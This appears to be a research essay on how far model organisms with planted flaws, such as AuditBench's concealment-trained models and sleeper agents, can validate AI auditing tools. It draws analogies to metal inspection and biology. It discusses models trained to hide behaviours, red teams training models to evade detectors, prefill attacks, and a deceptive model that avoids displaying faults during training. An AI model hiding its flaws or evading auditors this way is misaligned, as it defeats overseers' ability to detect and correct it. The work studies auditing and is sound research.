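They also raise an objection to their own plan. A model that misbehaves because its prompt tells it to may respond to a remedy differently from one that acquired the same aim in training. They therefore propose planting each behaviour by several mechanisms and looking for conclusions that hold for all of them. For example, researchers could first prompt a model to misbehave, then train it to do so without the prompt, and see whether the result changes.

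This is good advice, but it works best when natural flaws fall within the range of the planted ones. A detector that works on six kinds of narrow finetuning will probably work on a seventh, but it may fail on a flaw that came from a few thousand examples scattered through ordinary training.

In *Three types of model organism*, Ward (2026) divides model organisms by purpose. Worst-case organisms make a problem as hard as possible to test a safety measure. Natural organisms show how a fault could arise in realistic training, for example when a developer trains a model's written reasoning to look good to a monitor. For constructed organisms, researchers train in the feared property directly, by a route no developer would take, so that others can study how such a model behaves.

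Ward hopes that bad behaviour is strictly harder to prevent in worst-case organisms than in the real model. A safety measure that works on the organism should then work on the real model too. Ward counts password-locked models, sleeper agents and AuditBench as worst-case organisms.

How to classify AuditBench is debatable. Sheshadri and colleagues concede that narrow finetuning may have left readable traces in its models. If it has, AuditBench is a worst case for some auditing methods and an easy case for others.

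### Is the worst case really worse?

One reader replied to Ward that relying on this hope was "patently bad security mindset". People who secure computer systems try to assume that an attacker will find any weakness they failed to test, so hoping that the test was hard enough gives them little assurance. The reader added that model organisms can show that a failure exists but can never prove that one doesn't.

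Ward replied that researchers using the method need good reason to believe that the planted problem is harder, and should not just hope that it is. This answers the complaint about hope, but researchers still have to find such a reason for each method they test.

Success on planted flaws cannot prove that a method will find every natural flaw in a neural network, but it can still count as evidence. Engineers cannot prove that an inspection will find every crack either. They accept statistical evidence from trials, which is useful if the trial flaws are suitable.

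Training a flawed model against the method under test could supply the reason Ward wants. In AI control, which tries to keep untrusted models from doing harm, a red team sometimes trains a model to make a deployment go as badly as possible, while a blue team tries to prevent the damage. Suppose a capable red team trains a model specifically to evade one detector, and the detector still works. A flaw that arose without pressure to evade that detector will probably be easier to find.

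This reasoning fails if ordinary training also pressures the model to evade the detector, which may happen unintentionally when a developer uses the detector's results to decide what to reward. It also fails if the red team trained the model against a different method from the one being tested, which is the main difficulty with AuditBench.

### Hard to question, but still readable

AuditBench's concealment training used confessions that Sheshadri and colleagues had obtained by prompting the model and by prefilling the start of its answers. The training therefore acted directly on what the model writes as the assistant, but not on its activations or on text it writes in other roles.

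This left some flaws readable. When the investigator could only chat with one model, it almost always missed that model's hostility to AI regulation, but with an activation oracle it found the hostility in 14 of 16 runs.

Another planted behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. Chatting with the target rarely exposed it, and no white-box tool helped. But when the target was made to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With a helper model to vary the prompts, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another. The models had learned not to disclose the favouritism when writing as an assistant, but this did not carry over to writing as a user.

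On models that received the stronger concealment training, the white-box tools on average did slightly worse than chat alone. This seems at first to count against the argument, because it could mean that the training removed or disguised the traces in the activations, even though it was not designed to.

There are at least two other explanations. The traces may have remained, but the investigator failed to interpret them. The researchers had also tuned their tools on 12 of the models, all with the weaker concealment training, so the tools might work less well on the others. To separate these explanations, researchers could retune the tools on strongly trained models and check the output without an investigator.

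Concealment training is therefore a fairly good reason to treat AuditBench as a hard test of direct questioning, but not of tools that read activations. For those tools, testers would need models trained to evade them, or other evidence that planted flaws leave traces no stronger than natural flaws do.

### If a method fails on planted flaws, will it fail on natural ones?

Failure on planted flaws is evidence of failure on natural ones only if the planted flaws are no harder to find. For success on planted flaws to give a lower bound on success on natural ones, the planted flaws must instead be at least as hard to find. An ultrasonic probe that misses a large, open notch will usually miss a tight crack of the same size. Likewise, a method that cannot find a behaviour planted by crude narrow finetuning seems unlikely to find one that leaves a fainter trace.

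A worst-case organism is a poor basis for this inference because its makers intended it to be harder than reality. Failure on it still shows that the method does not catch everything, but gives little idea of how often the method will fail in practice.

Accidental damage can also make a planted flaw harder to find, which may be why the logit lens did poorly on some of the yes-or-no models before Wang and colleagues retrained them. In a similar exception from eddy-current inspection, fatigue cracks in Ross's steel tubes gave stronger signals than notches did.

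Failure on planted flaws is therefore most informative when the flaws are easy to find and the models are otherwise normal. Wang and colleagues list 11 earlier projects that built model organisms. All reported how often the planted behaviour occurred, but only four reported clear measurements of general knowledge, and none fully measured ordinary conversation. Anyone interpreting a failure on those models would first need to rule out damage to the models' other abilities.

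### If a method succeeds on planted flaws, will it succeed on natural ones?

Success on planted flaws counts as evidence about natural ones if the planted flaws are at least as hard to find, or if the method responds to something both kinds share. A high score alone does not establish either condition.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use two deception probes built by other researchers to show how a score can mislead. One probe was trained on pairs of instructed honest and dishonest statements, the other on role-play. Gupta and colleagues tested both on text that looked deceptive but was meant honestly, such as sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, and an actor rehearsing a liar's line. They also had the model speak as a medieval peasant, whose false statements come from limited knowledge. The probes often flagged these texts as deceptive.

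A probe that responds to falsehood or villainous language will do well on constructed lies that contain plenty of both, but it could miss a natural lie that is polite and technically true. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend negative controls, cases that look like the target but lack the property the detector is supposed to find. In metal inspection, a scratch or an uncracked rivet hole can serve as a negative control.

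The controls should include harmless models that have received unusual training. Gupta and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular but innocuous aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers to unrelated questions then counted as misaligned. After training on crude toilet themes, the figure was 4.5%. A detector that distinguishes a model with a planted flaw from an untouched model may just be detecting the side effects of unusual training data.

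Even the behaviour rate, which researchers match when comparing models, depends on how the answers are judged. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judge models and different rules for borderline cases, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Two models that match under one judge may not match under another, much as two cracks of equal length may have different depths.

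Success on planted flaws is most informative about natural ones when the method detects the misbehaviour itself. If a model flatters users in ordinary conversation, an auditor can see the flattery whether it was planted or natural, as long as it produces the same answers to the same prompts. However, natural flaws may not appear on the prompts the auditor tries.

Methods that detect a by-product of planting, including some black-box methods, are much less reliable guides to natural flaws. Text completion, for example, may work well on document-trained models only because they produce more text like their training documents, which a model with a natural flaw would not be expected to do.

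### Does the better method stay better?

An auditor choosing between two tools may not need to know either one's true detection rate. It can be enough to know which is better. Let A and B be the tools' scores on planted flaws, with A higher than B, and let c_A and c_B be the changes in their scores when they move to natural flaws. A stays ahead if

(A − B) + (c_A − c_B) > 0

Both scores can fall a long way without changing the order, as long as A keeps some of its lead. In the invented table at the start, the white-box tool leads questioning by 50 points on planted flaws. On natural flaws, the tool scores 40 points lower and questioning scores 30 points higher, so questioning leads by 20.

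In AuditBench, text completion with a helper had a large lead over chat alone on average, but little or none on the hardest group of models. If natural flaws resemble that group, the benchmark's best tool is barely worth adding to chat.

The ranking of two methods on planted flaws is more likely to hold for natural flaws when they are versions of one method, such as two probes that read the same activations, because a difference between planted and natural flaws will probably affect both in much the same way. The ranking is least likely to hold between methods that depend on different things, such as white-box and black-box tools.

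An online discussion, *I support the “focus on downstream tasks” pivot*, suggests that even natural flaws could rank methods in the wrong order if they come from today's models. Its first author argues that prefilling a model's answer works well now because current models don't check for it. More capable models may detect and resist it. Researchers could test this by telling a model organism about prefill attacks, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents, and comparing prefilling with white-box methods. The author expects that the results might contradict those from ordinary models but still be a better guide to the future.

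A reply in the same discussion accepts model organisms built to test one narrow thing, but doubts that experimenting freely with them leads to discoveries that hold elsewhere. The two positions are close. A model organism made to resist prefilling can give evidence about prefilling. But its makers chose only that property, so its other features may be no more realistic than before.

### Three advantages that metal inspectors have

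Engineers can use physics to relate a notch to a crack. Given the notch's width, the metal's conductivity and the frequency, they can estimate how much an open gap adds to an eddy-current signal. Their calculations often leave out the roughness of the crack's faces and the contact between them, but engineers know what they have left out and can measure it on real cracks.

AI researchers have no equation that predicts how strong a trace a training recipe will leave. The closest they have is the overfitting explanation, which predicts that broader training data will weaken the trace, but not by how much.

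Researchers also cannot easily replace the missing theory with a transfer function, because that method needs measurements on real cracks in at least one kind of specimen. For neural networks, the equivalent would be a group of models whose natural flaws researchers know well enough to score a detector against.

Engineers can also check a reading by cutting the specimen open. AI researchers have no equivalent check, because they can already see every number in the network and still can't determine its goals or beliefs from them.

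Researchers do have some partial substitutes, such as replaying a transcript with altered evidence, as Anthropic did after its hacking incidents. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* also proposes giving a model a private scratchpad or tool and hiding what it does there from the process that rewards it. Training then doesn't directly reward the model for making its private work look innocent, so that work may reveal why the model acted as it did. This is weaker than measuring a crack, because a model may not write down everything that influences it.

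AI researchers have one advantage over engineers, who ruin a specimen for further tests when they cut it open. A developer can copy a model exactly, test it thousands of times and keep the original. The developer can also repeat part of the model's training with one thing changed.

The third advantage is that a crack, although it may close when the load changes, behaves the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it. A language model, however, can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, and its training text may include papers on auditing methods.

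Hubinger and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a model is already deceptive and, to make researchers worry less, avoids displaying the fault they are trying to train into it. Hubinger and colleagues think this would be difficult because the model would have to control its answers during training in a way that steered its own later development. They also expect less skilful deceivers to appear first, which would give researchers some warning.

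None of the three advantages has a full counterpart in neural networks. The comparison with metal is still useful as a warning, because it shows how a test can go wrong even when the flaw is simple and physics describes it well. It offers little reassurance, though, because the success of a correction factor for notches is no reason to expect a similar one for model organisms.

### What biologists ask of a specimen

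Biologists also have to draw conclusions about one thing from another without an equation linking them. A drug trial on mice is useful only if we can learn something about people from it, and philosophers have tried to specify when we can.

Ankeny and Leonelli (2020), in *Model Organisms*, describe an organism by its representational scope, the range of other species it can stand for, and its representational target, the feature it is supposed to represent. A benchmark of flawed language models also needs both. If the benchmark tests auditing methods, its target is the detectability of natural flaws. A model trained to flatter may represent flattery well but still be a poor guide to how detectable natural flattery is.

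The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes an account in which every scientific model needs a key, a rule for translating features of the model into claims about the target. A knockdown factor is a simple key that might translate a notch signal of 5 volts into a crack signal of 3 volts. The philosopher Lorenzo Sartori separates broad keys, which are general background assumptions, from local keys, which connect particular properties. Only local keys can justify claiming that the model is accurate, and scientists have to establish them case by case.

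AI researchers have many broad keys, such as the knowledge that a model with a planted behaviour and an ordinary one have the same architecture and mostly the same training. A local key would be a measured relation between how often a tool finds a planted behaviour and how often it finds the same behaviour when nobody planted it. The condition for a lower bound is a weak local key, because it gives only the direction of the difference between these two rates.

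According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levy and Currie regard model organisms as specimens from a larger population, rather than relying on keys. Biologists can extrapolate from a specimen because of what they already know about shared ancestry and about mechanisms that evolution has preserved.

On this view, a Llama model with a planted flaw is a good specimen for many purposes, because it shares almost all of its training with the ordinary Llama. A finding about how it processes grammar would probably apply to the ordinary Llama too. But the planted flaw comes from the short stretch of training that the two models don't share, so their shared training gives much less support to conclusions about the flaw.

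The encyclopedia also reports doubts about using neural networks as model organisms for animals, because the two share no evolutionary history. This objection is weaker for auditing research, which uses one network to learn about another, because the two networks may well have a common origin.

Jessica Bolker's distinction between exemplars and surrogates is probably the most useful one for auditing. An exemplar represents a whole class, as a fruit fly may represent invertebrates in genetics. A surrogate replaces a particular target and has to respond to an experimenter's intervention as the target would, but only in the respects that matter to the study. A planted flaw in an auditing test is a surrogate, and the intervention is the auditing method. The planted flaw can differ from a natural one in any way that does not affect that method.

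Benchmark users need a much stronger argument to treat the same models as representative of hidden misbehaviour in general, because the models would then have to represent natural flaws for every method anyone might try.

A calibration notch or a planted flaw can be useful for checking a tool even if it doesn't resemble a natural flaw. Similarly, doctors once used rabbits as pregnancy tests because rabbits react to human hormones, and it did not matter whether rabbits reproduce like people. An auditing team could check each week that its tool still finds a familiar backdoor. The check would reveal a broken tool, but passing it would not be evidence about natural flaws.

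Biologists have also found that a specimen can be too uniform. In 1906, the Wistar Institute began standardising laboratory rats, and the reduced variation made experiments easier to repeat. But highly standardised animals can be representative of fewer of the populations researchers want to learn about, so some researchers now reintroduce microbes to laboratory mice before using them to study human disease.

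Adding variety does not necessarily make a specimen natural, though. The philosopher Nemati argues that richer surroundings in animal behaviour research require new equipment and procedures, which shape what the animals do. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues added ordinary chat data to the training of their medical models, the models picked up the style of those conversations.
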